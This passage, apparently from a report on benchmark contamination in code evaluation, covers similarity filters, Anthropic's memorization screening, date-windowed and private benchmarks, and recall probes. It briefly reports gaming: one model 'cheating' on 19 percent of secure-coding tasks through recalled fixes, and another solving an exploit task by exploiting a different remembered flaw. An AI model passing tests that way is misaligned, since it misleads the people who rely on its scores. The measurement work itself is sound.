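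The first drop, from 30.5 to 22.6 percent, is much better established than readers might infer from the standard errors in the table. If the two scores came from separate samples, the difference of 7.9 points would be only about 1.6 times its standard error. But the 133 kept items count toward both scores, so most of the chance variation cancels out. By the formula for the drop, its standard error is 0.189 times that of the difference between the removed and the kept items, or about 1.8 points, which makes the drop 4.5 times its standard error. Reporting the standard error of the drop itself would be more useful than giving each score a separate error bar, which can lead readers to dismiss a drop that is very unlikely to be chance.

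None of this shows whether exposure or easier items caused the drop.

### Comparing models on the same items

Riddell and colleagues also compared models' filtered scores. StarCoderBase led Pythia by 23.8 points on all of MBPP, but by only 13.9 points after the team removed items with similarity scores above 80. They suggested that contamination might account for much of the gap between models.

But the two filtered scores cover different items. StarCoderBase's covers the 246 items without a close match in StarCoderData, and Pythia's covers the 443 without one in the Pile. This difference may explain part of the change in the lead. To compare two models fairly, an evaluator has to remove the same items for both.

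The team's difficulty check scored two of the models on the same groups of items, so it can be used to measure the effect of filtering each model separately. On all of MBPP, StarCoderBase led CodeGen-NL by 22.0 points. Removing each model's own perfect matches reduces the lead to 15.4 points. Removing the 104 items with a perfect match in StarCoderData from both models' scores reduces it to 12.1 points, with StarCoderBase at 33.8 percent and CodeGen-NL at 21.7. About a third of this narrowing is missing when the models are filtered separately, because nearly all of those 104 items stay in CodeGen-NL's score, and it did badly on them.

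On HumanEval, the same shared filter leaves the lead almost unchanged, at 15.8 points instead of 15.9. CodeGen-NL had also seen about half of the removed items, so both models lost a similar number of passes. A shared filter can leave a lead intact because both models benefited from exposure, and readers could not tell from the lead alone that both scores were too high.

### Keeping difficulty constant

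A similarity filter changes the mix of easy and hard items unless similarity and difficulty are unrelated. Suppose a benchmark has 100 easy items and 100 hard ones, and a model passes 80 percent of the easy items and 30 percent of the hard ones, whether or not it has seen them. Its full score is 55 percent. The filter removes 60 easy items and 20 hard ones, because easy code has more close matches. The model passes 32 of the 40 remaining easy items and 24 of the 80 remaining hard ones, so its filtered score is 46.7 percent, more than eight points lower even though exposure had no effect.

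Reweighting corrects this. The evaluator calculates separate pass rates for the kept easy items and the kept hard items, then combines them in the benchmark's original proportions. Half of 80 plus half of 30 is 55, so the drop disappears. In matching, a closely related method, the evaluator pairs each removed item with a kept item of about the same difficulty and compares the pass rates of the two groups. This measures the effect of exposure more directly, but the evaluator has to leave out items that have no match.

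Both methods need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on whether the tested model has seen the item. Contest sites publish difficulty ratings based on how human entrants did. For repository fixes, the size of the gold patch is a rough substitute. Another option is the pass rate of a model that never saw the solutions, such as CodeGen-NL's on MBPP.

Regression uses every item instead of discarding some. If $d_i$ is the difficulty of item i, an evaluator can fit

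$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 d_i + \beta_2 s_i$$

and then use the fitted equation to predict the pass rate of all N items as if each had the same low similarity $s_0$:

$$S_{\text{adj}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{p}(d_i, s_0)$$

The adjusted score is an estimate for the whole benchmark, so the mix of difficulty stays the same, but it requires a stronger assumption about how similarity affects success. The equation assumes that the log-odds of passing rise steadily with similarity, whereas StarCoderBase's pass rate on MBPP barely changes between the two middle bands and then jumps from 42 to 71 percent at a perfect match. A separate term for perfect matches would fit these results better. If hardly any easy items have low similarity, the adjusted score is also an extrapolation that depends mostly on the form of equation the evaluator chose.

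The filtered score is still worth publishing because it is much easier to understand and check than either alternative. Where item difficulty is known, reports should also give an adjusted score, especially if the filter removes a large part of the benchmark. For example, the 60 HumanEval items left for StarCoderBase at the strictest threshold may be a poor sample of the full benchmark.

### A memorization filter for repository fixes

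In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports on the model's testing, Anthropic applied a different kind of filter to SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and the public part of Pro. Anthropic had tried to remove benchmark material from the training data but still found signs of memorization in all three benchmarks. In one case, the model designed, built and tested its own solution, then at the end seemed to recall the gold patch and reproduced its exact helper functions.

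Anthropic looked for signs of recall in the answers instead of searching a corpus. A Claude model compared each patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability of memorization. It looked for signs such as identical code where other approaches were possible, or comments with the same distinctive wording. Anthropic instructed it to disregard similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A second, rule-based check flagged patches that shared a lot of comment text with the gold patch.

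Anthropic ran both detectors on every attempt by Mythos Preview and two older models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. If either detector flagged any attempt by any model, Anthropic removed the item for all three, so their filtered scores always cover the same items.

Anthropic then varied the threshold across its whole range. The filter keeps every item at 1.0 and removes 8 to 15 percent of each benchmark at 0.7, the threshold Anthropic uses as its reference. At 0.7, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 percentage points. The last column of the table subtracts the full 3.5 points from each lead, though the narrowing may have been smaller on some benchmarks.

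| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Full lead | Lead after the largest narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 | 9.6 |
| Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 | 20.9 |

Mythos Preview stayed well ahead at every threshold, but the results became unstable at the strictest ones, where fewer than about 30 items were left. Anthropic concluded that memorization does not explain the improvement. It also cited similar gains on internal benchmarks that are not in any training corpus, but outsiders can't check those.

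Publishing scores for the whole range of cutoffs is much better than publishing one filtered score, because readers can see that the result does not depend on a convenient choice. Mythos Preview's pass rate stayed about the same as the filter relaxed and flagged items returned, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because filtering can hardly change a score as high as 93.9 percent. Even if the filter removed 15 percent of Verified and the model had passed every one of those items, its score would fall only to 92.8 percent. The model's lead over older models is a better test, because an older model's score can still rise a long way when the filter removes items that it failed.

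The older models' pass rates fell as the flagged items were added back, so those items were harder for them than the rest. Anthropic acknowledged that this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the more difficult items, which the older models could not solve on their own. It is also consistent with a stronger model solving harder problems and sometimes writing the same code as the developers, and the curves don't show which explanation is correct.

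Anthropic calls the shared filter conservative against Mythos Preview because it also removes items that only an older model may have memorized. Removing those items does lower Mythos Preview's own score if it passed them, but it can also widen its lead over the older model. For example, if two models pass 90 and 80 of 100 items and the filter removes ten that both passed, their scores become 80 and 70 out of 90, and the lead grows from 10 to 11.1 percentage points. The better argument for a shared filter is that it compares the models on identical items.

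The share of items removed is also a poor estimate of how much the models memorized. If each of the three models made five attempts, every item had 15 chances of being flagged. An auditor that wrongly flagged 1 percent of attempts, independently of one another, would remove 14 percent of the items even if no model had memorized anything. Mistakes would tend to cluster on the same items, which would lower that figure, but Anthropic's 8 to 15 percent could still include many false flags.

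### A simulated lead made entirely of memorized answers

A simulation from the blog Philosophical Hacker challenges Anthropic's conclusion. Its code, which kmdupr33 published on GitHub as *anthropic-error*, creates 500 imaginary items and two imaginary models named after Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The simulated Opus passes each item with probability 0.8. Every item also receives a random memorization score between 0.05 and 0.9, unrelated to whether the model passed.

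The simulated Mythos starts with the same results and scores as Opus. The code then turns about half of Opus's failures into passes and raises the memorization score of each by a random amount between 0.1 and 0.65, with scores capped at 0.9. Mythos therefore passes 90 percent of the items, and its whole 10-point lead comes from answers that the simulation treats as memorized. A working filter should remove most of this lead, but in the simulation the two curves stay about nine or ten points apart.

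However, the code filters each model by its own scores, whereas Anthropic removed an item for every model if it was flagged for any of them. This difference accounts for most of the result. When the separate filter removes a memorized item from the simulated Mythos's results, the item usually stays in Opus's results as a failure, and Opus's pass rate stays at 80 percent at every threshold. A shared filter removes the item from both, which raises Opus's pass rate because Opus had failed that item.

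The average result under each rule can be calculated from the probabilities in the code. At a threshold of 0.7, a memorized answer falls below the threshold 32 percent of the time, and any other answer 76 percent of the time. The filter therefore keeps about 360 items, including 16 with memorized answers that only Mythos got right. Under a shared filter, Mythos's whole lead comes from those 16 items, which are 4.5 percent of the items kept. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

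| Threshold | Items kept for Mythos | Mythos | Opus, separate filter | Lead, separate filter | Opus, shared filter | Lead, shared filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 90.0% | 80.0% | 10.0 | 80.0% | 10.0 |
| 0.7 | 360 | 89.4% | 80.0% | 9.4 | 84.9% | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 245 | 89.2% | 80.0% | 9.2 | 86.5% | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 134 | 89.0% | 80.0% | 9.0 | 88.1% | 0.9 |

On average, the shared filter removes more than half of the false lead at 0.7 and nearly all of it at 0.3, though a single run of the simulation will differ somewhat, particularly in the last row. The filter does this even though the simulated auditor, at 0.7, misses about a third of the memorized answers and wrongly flags about a quarter of the others.

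The objection, as coded in the simulation, therefore fails against the method Anthropic used. Under a shared filter, the simulation reproduces one feature of Anthropic's curves. As flagged items return, the stronger model's pass rate stays nearly level while the weaker model's falls. But the simulated curves almost meet at strict thresholds, and Anthropic's did not. This difference is evidence that memorized answers of the kind the auditor can detect do not account for the stronger model's whole lead.

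### Memorization that the auditor misses

A different version of the objection still holds. In the simulation, memorized answers get higher similarity scores than other answers. If they got the same scores, the filter would remove memorized and other items at equal rates, and the false 10-point lead would still average 10 points at every threshold, even with a shared filter.

That kind of memorization is plausible for repository fixes. A model may have memorized which file the developers changed and what was wrong with it, but write different code to fix it. The solution to the hardest part of the task would then come from training data, but the patch would contain no distinctive comments or identical helper functions. The auditor looks for resemblance to the gold patch, so it would probably give this patch a low score.

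Anthropic describes its detectors as imperfect but does not give their miss rate, the share of memorized answers that they fail to flag. Its published figures do show how high the miss rate would have to be for memorization to explain everything. Suppose that a lead L consists entirely of items that only the stronger model passed, all of them from memory. If the auditor misses a share m of these items and the filter removes a share r of the benchmark, the remaining lead is

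$$L' = \frac{m\,L}{1-r} \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \frac{L'(1-r)}{L}$$

On Verified, L is 13.1 points and L′ is at least 9.6. With r at its maximum of 15 percent, the auditor would have to miss at least 62 percent of the memorized answers. The minimum is 54 percent for Multilingual and 73 percent for Pro. These are rough minimums because, in reality, each model also solves some items that the other does not.

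An auditor that catches half of all memorized answers would rule out the most extreme explanation on all three benchmarks, but one that catches only a quarter would rule it out at most on Pro, and only narrowly. Even with a good auditor, memorization could account for part of the lead. How much the filtered scores prove therefore depends on the auditor's miss rate, which readers don't have.

Anthropic or another developer could measure how well the filter works by contaminating a model on purpose. The developer would train a copy of a model on the gold patches for a random half of the items, test it on both halves and run the auditor on all the answers. Because the split is random, the two halves should be equally difficult, and any large difference in pass rates would come from the training. If the filter works, removing the flagged items should lower the pass rate on the trained half to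 about that of the other half. Any remaining gap would come from memorization that the auditor missed.

The same experiment could use rewritten patches or discussions of the bug instead of the patches themselves to test whether the auditor catches less literal recall. The auditor would probably miss it. Even with gold patches, the experiment might overstate how much recall the auditor catches, since a model trained repeatedly on a patch is more likely to reproduce it verbatim than one trained on it once among billions of documents. To measure false positives, developers could run the auditor on fixes that maintainers merged after the model's training cutoff. Any flags would be false positives because the model can't have memorized those fixes.

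### Filtered scores in later system cards

Anthropic did not repeat the analysis for its next models of this class. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June, gives full scores on the same three benchmarks but no filtered ones, and refers readers to the Mythos Preview card for memorization screening. That screening covered a different model's answers, and a newer model may have trained on different data and may have memorized more of it. The June card does correct Anthropic's April claim that Pro has no public leakage of reference solutions, which appeared in the same document that reported signs of memorization on Pro. The new wording is "reduced public ground-truth leakage".

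An outside test suggests that a new screening would have been worthwhile. Endor Labs, a software security company, tested Fable 5 on 200 tasks that measure whether a model can write safe code. It confirmed cheating on 38 of them (19 percent) and attributed almost all of it to memorized fixes from the original projects. The company uses a different benchmark and its own definition of cheating, so the rate doesn't apply to SWE-bench, but the result shows that recall of public fixes was still common after Mythos Preview.

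Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 no longer includes Verified. It reports 81.2 percent on Pro and 89.1 percent on Multilingual for Fable 5.1, but gives no filtered scores and does not mention the earlier screening.

Cost is not a convincing reason to omit the analysis. The three benchmarks in the Mythos Preview study have 1,528 items in total, so three models making five attempts at each item would give the auditor about 23,000 patches to read. Di and colleagues paid one cent per comparison, and at that rate the audit would cost around $230. Their texts were much shorter than real patches, but even ten times that amount would be small compared with the cost of running the models on the benchmarks.

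Another way to respond to suspected contamination is to replace the items, as OpenAI did in security testing. The coding table on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only scores on the full benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that exposure to old flaws had inflated this result, so it built a second version from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ends. Astra scored 39.0 percent on the new version, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5 percent. The two versions may not use the same scoring method, so Astra's drop from 100 percent does not measure contamination.

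Filtering could not have settled OpenAI's question about the original benchmark, because a model that passes every item scores 100 percent whichever items the filter removes. A filter like Anthropic's would also have missed one of the suspicious cases. Astra received the description and patch for a 2023 flaw, failed to exploit it, and then completed the task by recalling and exploiting a different flaw, from 2024. An auditor that compares each answer only with the reference for the same item would have found little resemblance.

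## New, private and rewritten tasks as substitutes for a similarity filter

A similarity filter needs the model's training corpus to search, but for most commercial models nobody outside the company has it. Benchmark makers can avoid the search by using items the model is unlikely to have seen: problems published after its training ended, code that was never public, or new versions of familiar tasks. Each method relies on an assumption about where the items came from, and none measures how closely they resemble older code.

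### Contest problems dated by release

Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, made the before-and-after-cutoff comparison into a scoring rule. Their benchmark collects problems from contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records the date of each contest. If $D_i$ is the date of problem i and T is the model's training cutoff, the score covers only the problems in the window

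$$W = \{\, i : D_i > T \,\}$$

If the developer has not published a cutoff, evaluators use the model's release date instead. To compare several models, an evaluator has to start the window after the latest of their cutoffs, so adding one newer model can shrink the test for all the others. The 2024 edition had 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024, but the team compared models only on the 349 published since September 2023, because DeepSeek's models came out that month and had apparently been trained on earlier problems.

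DeepSeek's base model with 33 billion parameters showed the clearest drop in the study. It passed about 60 percent of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September. Harder contests are an unlikely explanation, because GPT-4 Turbo, whose training cutoff precedes all the problems, showed no comparable drop. DeepSeek's scores on AtCoder problems also stayed fairly level, perhaps because its training data included fewer of them. Codestral, Mistral's code model, showed a smaller drop that is harder to interpret. It passed 36.5 percent of the problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3 percent of later ones. If the problems were spread evenly over the months, that difference is less than twice its standard error.

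A simple before-and-after comparison can also mislead even when the difference is not due to chance. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models on forecasting questions whose answers became known only after the models' cutoffs. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, though they could not have memorized any of the answers, probably because a model knows more about the period close to its cutoff. This should matter little for contest problems, but a repository issue may involve a library version released after the model's training. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out exposure either, since opposing effects can cancel out.

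Zhang and Stadie's remedy is to compare the model with control models whose exposure does not change at the same date. If m is the tested model's pass rate and c the average pass rate of the controls, the jump at the cutoff is

$$J = (m_{\text{before}} - c_{\text{before}}) - (m_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{after}})$$

They applied this to LiveCodeBench, which by then had 1,055 problems, using models with 2025 cutoffs as controls. Those models could have trained on problems from both sides of each date, so a change in their scores should mostly reflect difficulty. GPT-4o's jump was 9.0 percentage points at its cutoff, October 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 9.5 points at its cutoff, April 2024. Neither had a significant jump at any other date tested.

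This is good evidence that exposure raised both models' scores on problems from the months before their cutoffs. The comparison covers only 160 days on each side of the cutoffs, so it doesn't estimate the effect on the whole benchmark. The effect could be larger for older problems, which had more time to spread before the cutoffs.

### Fresh issues from GitHub

SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live apply the same idea to repository fixes. Both automate the SWE-bench method, including its most laborious step, which is getting each old version of a project to install and run its tests.

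For *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) narrowed about 450,000 pull requests to 21,336 working Python tasks and chose 294 of them for the benchmark. A language model wrote the installation instructions and succeeded for at least one task in 31 percent of the repositories, so projects that are hard to install are largely missing. The team itself runs every model five times, with the same prompts and agent program, which lets the model run commands and edit files step by step.

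The SWE-rebench leaderboard marks a result as potentially contaminated if the evaluation includes issues created before the model's release. Its website still described this rule in May 2026. Using the release date is cautious, since developers normally stop collecting training data earlier. But the mark applies to the whole result, so a result that includes one old issue gets the same warning as one that includes fifty. If the leaderboard also published each model's result on each issue, with the issue's date, readers could exclude just the old issues.

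SWE-bench-Live, from Microsoft, started with 1,319 tasks based on issues from January 2024 to April 2025. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) report in *SWE-bench Goes Live!* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run with the OpenHands agent program, resolved 43.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified but only 19.25 percent of the new tasks under the same settings. The gap raised their concern about overfitting to SWE-bench.

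But the new tasks are also harder. Their gold patches average 102.6 lines in 3.3 files, about three times as many lines as in the original SWE-bench. The same system resolved 48 percent of issues whose gold patch changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10 percent of those whose patch exceeded 100 lines. Human reviewers had also screened Verified for vague descriptions.

A comparison within SWE-bench-Live avoids some of these differences. The system resolved 22.96 percent of the 216 issues from repositories that SWE-bench also uses and 18.89 percent of the 1,103 from other repositories, even though the SWE-bench repositories are larger. Zhang and colleagues see this as further evidence of overfitting. But the gap is only about 1.3 times its standard error, and familiarity with a project would help a model resolve new issues even if it had never seen their fixes.

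If a benchmark covers a fixed date range, newer models may have seen its tasks in training. Microsoft adds 50 Python issues a month to the test set of SWE-bench-Live but keeps two smaller sets frozen so that leaderboard scores stay comparable. One of these, Lite, has 300 issues from October 2024 to March 2025. When the team posted results for Claude 4.5 in December 2025, it noted in the *SWE-bench-Live* repository that the model might have seen the answers, because its knowledge cutoff was July 2025, which is later than every issue in Lite. Users can choose a later start month when they run the evaluation themselves.

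Both projects were still growing in 2026. SWE-bench-Live (2025) had 1,565 tasks from 164 repositories by June 2025, and Microsoft released a set in other programming languages in January 2026 and one for Windows in March. *RepoLaunch* (2026) describes the agent that builds these sets. *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) lists 860 Python tasks as of June, divided by month.

### Comparing scores from different windows

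A narrow date window leaves few problems. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, used a recent LiveCodeBench window of 70 problems. For 12 of them, the stored reference solution failed the problem's tests, in every case because of defects in the released files, so the test set was the remaining 58. At a pass rate of 50 percent, a score on 58 problems has a standard error of 6.6 percentage points.

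SWE-rebench's results for February 2026 come from 57 tasks. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* summary puts Claude Opus 4.6 first at 65.3 percent and DeepSeek-V3.2 sixth at 60.9. The choice of tasks alone gives each score a standard error of up to 6.5 points, so another 57 tasks could easily change the order of the top six. SWE-rebench has since moved to larger batches. The May update added 110 tasks, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*.

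Published error figures can hide this problem. In the 2025 SWE-rebench paper, GPT-4.1 resolved 31.1 percent of the January issues and 26.7 percent of those from March and April, the only noticeable decline among the models tested. The drop of 4.4 points is large relative to the paper's standard errors of 0.8 and 1.1 points, but those errors measure only how much the score varies when the model repeats the same tasks. The published pass@5 figures imply that the two windows had 117 and 105 tasks, and a different selection of issues could add a standard error of up to six points to the difference. Most of the later window also precedes GPT-4.1's release on April 14, so the comparison is not clean by the leaderboard's own rule.

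Testing two versions of a model on the same pair of benchmarks is more informative. Badertdinov and colleagues did this for DeepSeek-V3.

| Version of DeepSeek-V3 | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| March 2025 | 39.7% | 21.3% |

The newer version gained 4.5 points on Verified and none on the fresh issues. Lower scores on SWE-rebench are not surprising, because nobody checks by hand that its issues are solvable, but this affects both versions. The difference in gains could mean that the newer version had more exposure to Verified, or that it really improved but only on well-described issues.

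Test conditions can also change between windows. AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* reports that in February 2026, SWE-rebench replaced its limit of 80 steps per task with a limit on how much text the model can handle at once. Microsoft warns that some SWE-bench-Live tasks become invalid over time and advises users to run the gold patches three times first. Users can then count only the tasks that still pass, so two laboratories may report scores for the same months with different denominators.

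Rerunning older models on each new window solves most of these problems. If three reference models all drop by five points, the new window is probably harder, which is enough to explain a five-point drop by the model under test. Rerunning takes more computing time, and companies eventually withdraw old models.

### Old problems with new dates

Jain and colleagues say their window is meant to ensure that a model has not encountered "the exact problem" in training. The word "exact" matters because the window can't exclude equivalent problems, and contest writers regularly build new stories around standard algorithms. Spiesberger and colleagues found a semantic duplicate for about three-quarters of Codeforces problems, which suggests how common this overlap could be under a broad definition.

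Repository issues can repeat old work too. Two projects may have the same bug because one copied code from the other, or a developer may report a fault in an old release that the maintainers have already fixed in a newer one. The issue can then be newer than the model's cutoff even though the fix is older.

The cutoff is uncertain because developers usually train a model on a large collection of text first and then on smaller datasets of instructions, conversations and worked solutions, which may be newer. Zhang and Stadie treat published cutoffs as approximations, and for one model, Qwen3.5, they had only the year. Their method also assumes that the model wasn't trained on data from after the cutoff and can't search the web during the test, since an agent with web access could look up the merged fix.

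Test problems can also influence developers without entering the training data. If a company chooses among several versions of a model by their scores on the latest LiveCodeBench problems, the chosen version's score on those problems will tend to slightly overstate its ability. It is therefore safer to start the window at the model's release date than at its training cutoff.

A similarity label would separate items with new content from items that are only recent. The search should cover documents that existed before the item did, since later copies don't affect whether it was novel at the time. An evaluator could then report two pass rates for the window, one for problems that have an older equivalent and one for the rest. The date complements the label by ruling out direct copies in a secret corpus that outsiders can't search.

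### Items from private code

Of SWE-Bench Pro's three sets, only the 276 items from startups' private code can test whether a model benefited from having seen the repositories. The other 858 withheld items come from public repositories, so a model may have trained on the fixes as part of the projects' code. Comparing a model's scores on these 858 items and the 731 published items can show only whether a developer has tuned the model to the published ones.

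A model could do worse on the startup code for reasons other than having relied on memory elsewhere. The startups' code may have less documentation, more unusual internal libraries or larger fixes. The lower score could also be due to chance. Anthropic reports a score of 77.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview on the public set. At about that pass rate, the difference between a score on 731 items and one on 276 has a standard error of about three points, so a gap of less than six points could easily be due to chance.

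Companies can also build benchmarks from their own code. Anthropic cited internal benchmarks of this kind when it argued that memorization did not explain Mythos Preview's gains. A company choosing a model for its programmers has an even better reason to build one, because its own repositories are the code it cares about. Such a benchmark doesn't have to convince anyone outside the company, and RepoLaunch, which is free to use, automates much of the setup.

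If the company wants to publish the score, though, readers have to trust that the test is good. Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to hidden test sets in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, and add that nobody can inspect the failures. OpenAI's audit found about 30 percent of Pro's public items broken, for example, but outsiders can't repeat it on the withheld items.

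Private tasks also become less secret as they are used. Matton and colleagues point out that testing a model through a company's online service sends the company the items, and that the company may later train on samples of such traffic. For a repository task, the company would receive the issue and the code but not the gold patch or the hidden tests. This is less harmful than a full leak, but the company's records would also contain the model's own attempts, some of them correct.

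Private code is not always novel, because programmers in private companies copy from public projects and answer sites, use the same frameworks as everyone else and accept suggestions from language models trained on public code. Scale AI could test this by searching public corpora for the changed lines of every gold patch and publishing the range of similarity scores for each of its three sets. If the startup items were as similar to public code as the public items are, keeping them private would have done little to make them unfamiliar. If they were much less similar, a lower pass rate on them would be more relevant to users whose own code is unusual.

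### Newly written problems

Matton and colleagues, from the AI company Cohere, commissioned 161 Python problems in the style of HumanEval, called Less Basic Python Problems (LBPP). The problem writers had experience in competitive programming and could take ideas from textbooks that were not freely available online, but could not copy exercises from the web or from a language model. Reviewers checked that none of the problems could be found easily with a web search, and the team rejected about a third of the proposed problems as unoriginal, too easy or ambiguous.

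All 28 models tested did worse on LBPP than on HumanEval or MBPP. The table shows the pass rates of four of them.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | LBPP | Rank on HumanEval | Rank on LBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 92% | 74% | 50% | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 80% | 63% | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 78% | 64% | 3 | 1 |
| Command R+ | 65% | 61% | 22% | 18 | 20 |

The lower scores provide almost no evidence about memorization, because the team had asked for problems that a strong model could not solve. Any model would do worse on problems chosen that way, whatever its training data.

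The changes in rank are more interesting. Mistral Large led GPT-4o by 2 points on HumanEval but trailed it by 13 on LBPP, which could mean that its developer had tuned it too closely to HumanEval. But once models score about 90 percent on a benchmark, it can't show how much they differ on harder work. Searching 28 models for the largest change will also turn up some that are due to chance. The result is a reason to examine Mistral Large more closely, but it doesn't establish that the model was overtuned.

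Matton and colleagues also measured how similar the new items were to existing ones. They computed embeddings of the problem descriptions in LBPP, HumanEval and MBPP, and compared each with its nearest neighbors in two large sets of machine-generated programming exercises that developers use for training. Most HumanEval items had a very close neighbor in evol-instruct, one of the two sets. Similarity was lower throughout for LBPP, even though its problems have much the same format.

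The team then added evol-instruct to the training of one of Cohere's models. The model's HumanEval score rose by 9 percent and its MBPP score by 2 percent, while its LBPP score did not change. One would expect this result if similarity to the training data determined the benefit. Difficulty could again explain it instead, since practice on easy exercises may not help with hard ones, whether or not the hard ones are new.

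These measurements are a useful start on a similarity label for LBPP, but they cover only two datasets and compare only the problem descriptions. A fuller label would also cover public code and compare solutions, because a problem with an original story may still have a familiar solution. It would also need a date, because the team that published LBPP in 2024 expected it to leak eventually, as HumanEval had. They had found at least 43 hits on GitHub for every HumanEval prompt. They still chose to publish LBPP rather than keep it private, so that others could inspect and use the problems.

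### Rewritten versions of known items

Rewriting an existing item takes less work than inventing one, and results on the new version can be compared with results on the original. Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026), in *Narrowing the Complexity Gap in the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, built GeneBench, a program that rewrites benchmark code without changing what the code does. It applies combinations of 22 kinds of change and keeps the versions that are most complex while still readable. They rewrote four benchmarks, including HumanEval, and tested 13 models on predicting a program's input or output, translating code and repairing bugs. Performance fell by 14.9 to 60.5 percent, and by 35.2 percent on average.

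One GeneBench example shows why this drop can't be taken as evidence of memorization. The original is a short function that trims a string and capitalizes its last letter. The rewritten version moves the capitalization to another file, runs it in a separate thread, and performs a statistical test on six unrelated numbers, then ignores the test result. It returns the same output, but by the researchers' measure it is 20 times as complex. A person who had never seen either version would need much longer to follow the second. The added difficulty is intentional, because GeneBench is meant to make simple benchmarks more like real software.

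After fine-tuning on other rewritten programs, the models also did worse on new GeneBench versions, by 17 percent on average. If the unfamiliar style had been the only obstacle, fine-tuning should have removed most of the drop. The result therefore suggests that the rewritten programs are harder, though some loss of recall may also contribute.

To separate the two, an evaluator could apply the same kind of rewriting to items from before and after the model's cutoff. Let O be the pass rate on original items and R the pass rate on their rewritten versions. The part of the drop that added difficulty does not explain is roughly

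$$M = (O_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}) - (O_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}})$$

Suppose rewriting lowers a model's score from 80 to 60 percent on the old items and from 70 to 60 percent on the new ones. Rewriting makes the task harder by about 10 points, and the other 10 points of the drop on the old items may be due to recall. The old and new items should be about equally difficult for this comparison to work. The estimate for recall is also likely to be too low, because exposure to an original can help a model with the rewritten version. In the reverse direction, Yang and colleagues found that training on rewritten HumanEval items more than doubled a model's score on the originals.

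The similarity label for a rewritten item should name the original and give the kind of match as "equivalent", as well as reporting a score. A GeneBench program does the same thing as its original but would probably get low text and syntax scores against it, so an automatic search might label it novel.

An evaluator could make several versions of every item, from one with renamed variables to a complete rewrite, and report the pass rate for each. The similarity score can still measure how far each version is from the original. Changing `badges` to `tickets` throughout a function and its description leaves the task just as easy for a programmer. If a model's pass rate fell by many points after that change alone, recall of the original would explain the drop much better than difficulty would.

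## Estimating exposure when the training data is secret

Most developers of leading models don't disclose their training data, so outsiders have to infer exposure from what the models do. They can ask a model to reproduce a fix, give it a task without enough information to solve it, measure how predictable a benchmark's text is to the model, or read the log of what it did during the test.

### Asking a model to recall the fix

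A February 2026 audit led OpenAI to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. In the audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question other models about every task. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, then had 15 turns to draw details of the task out of GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It could vary its instructions and questions, write the opening words of the other model's answer, and build on what had worked in earlier turns.

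After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new task-specific information the answer contained and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 had the solution and might have given it away, so a second judge checked the strong cases for hints that revealed too much. OpenAI staff then reviewed the one strong example that the company published for each model.

The Gemini example is the most convincing. The prompt contained only the ID of a Django task, which is a project name and a number, so Gemini could not have worked out the bug or the fix from it. Gemini still described the bug, a username check that accepts a trailing newline, and wrote the fix with the correct file, line numbers and new pattern.

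Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and method in Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a comment and four lines of code exactly. But the gold patch, the benchmark's reference fix, deletes those lines, so they were already in Astropy before the fix. Opus could have learned them from any earlier copy of the project, and a model taking the test can read them in the repository. The example shows that Opus memorized some of Astropy's source code, but it is weak evidence that Opus was trained on the fix.

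GPT-5.2 received part of a sentence saying that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It wrote the two lines that the gold patch adds, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention. But it put them before the code that looks for the username under an alternative field name, instead of after it as in the gold patch. Its version would reject every login that supplies the username that way, although OpenAI calls it the exact gold patch.

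The audit shows that all three models recalled material from some tasks, but OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks received each grade. It also gives no results for fixes merged after the models' training cutoffs, so the false positive rate is unknown. The audit therefore can't show the contamination rate or how many points exposure added to a score. A failed probe also doesn't rule out exposure.

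Results are easier to interpret when the test uses a fixed prompt and a control group. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which presents a benchmark for coding agents, gave models the first 40 percent of a hunk (one continuous block of changes in a patch) and asked for the rest. A continuation counted as near-verbatim if its similarity to the original was at least 0.9. Claude Opus 5.5 produced near-verbatim continuations for 19.2 percent of the benchmark's hunks and Claude Fable 5 for 15.1 percent. The GPT, GLM and Kimi models did so for 1.7 to 9.7 percent, about the same as their rates of 1.5 to 9.0 percent on the control code, which was written in the same repositories after the models' training cutoffs.

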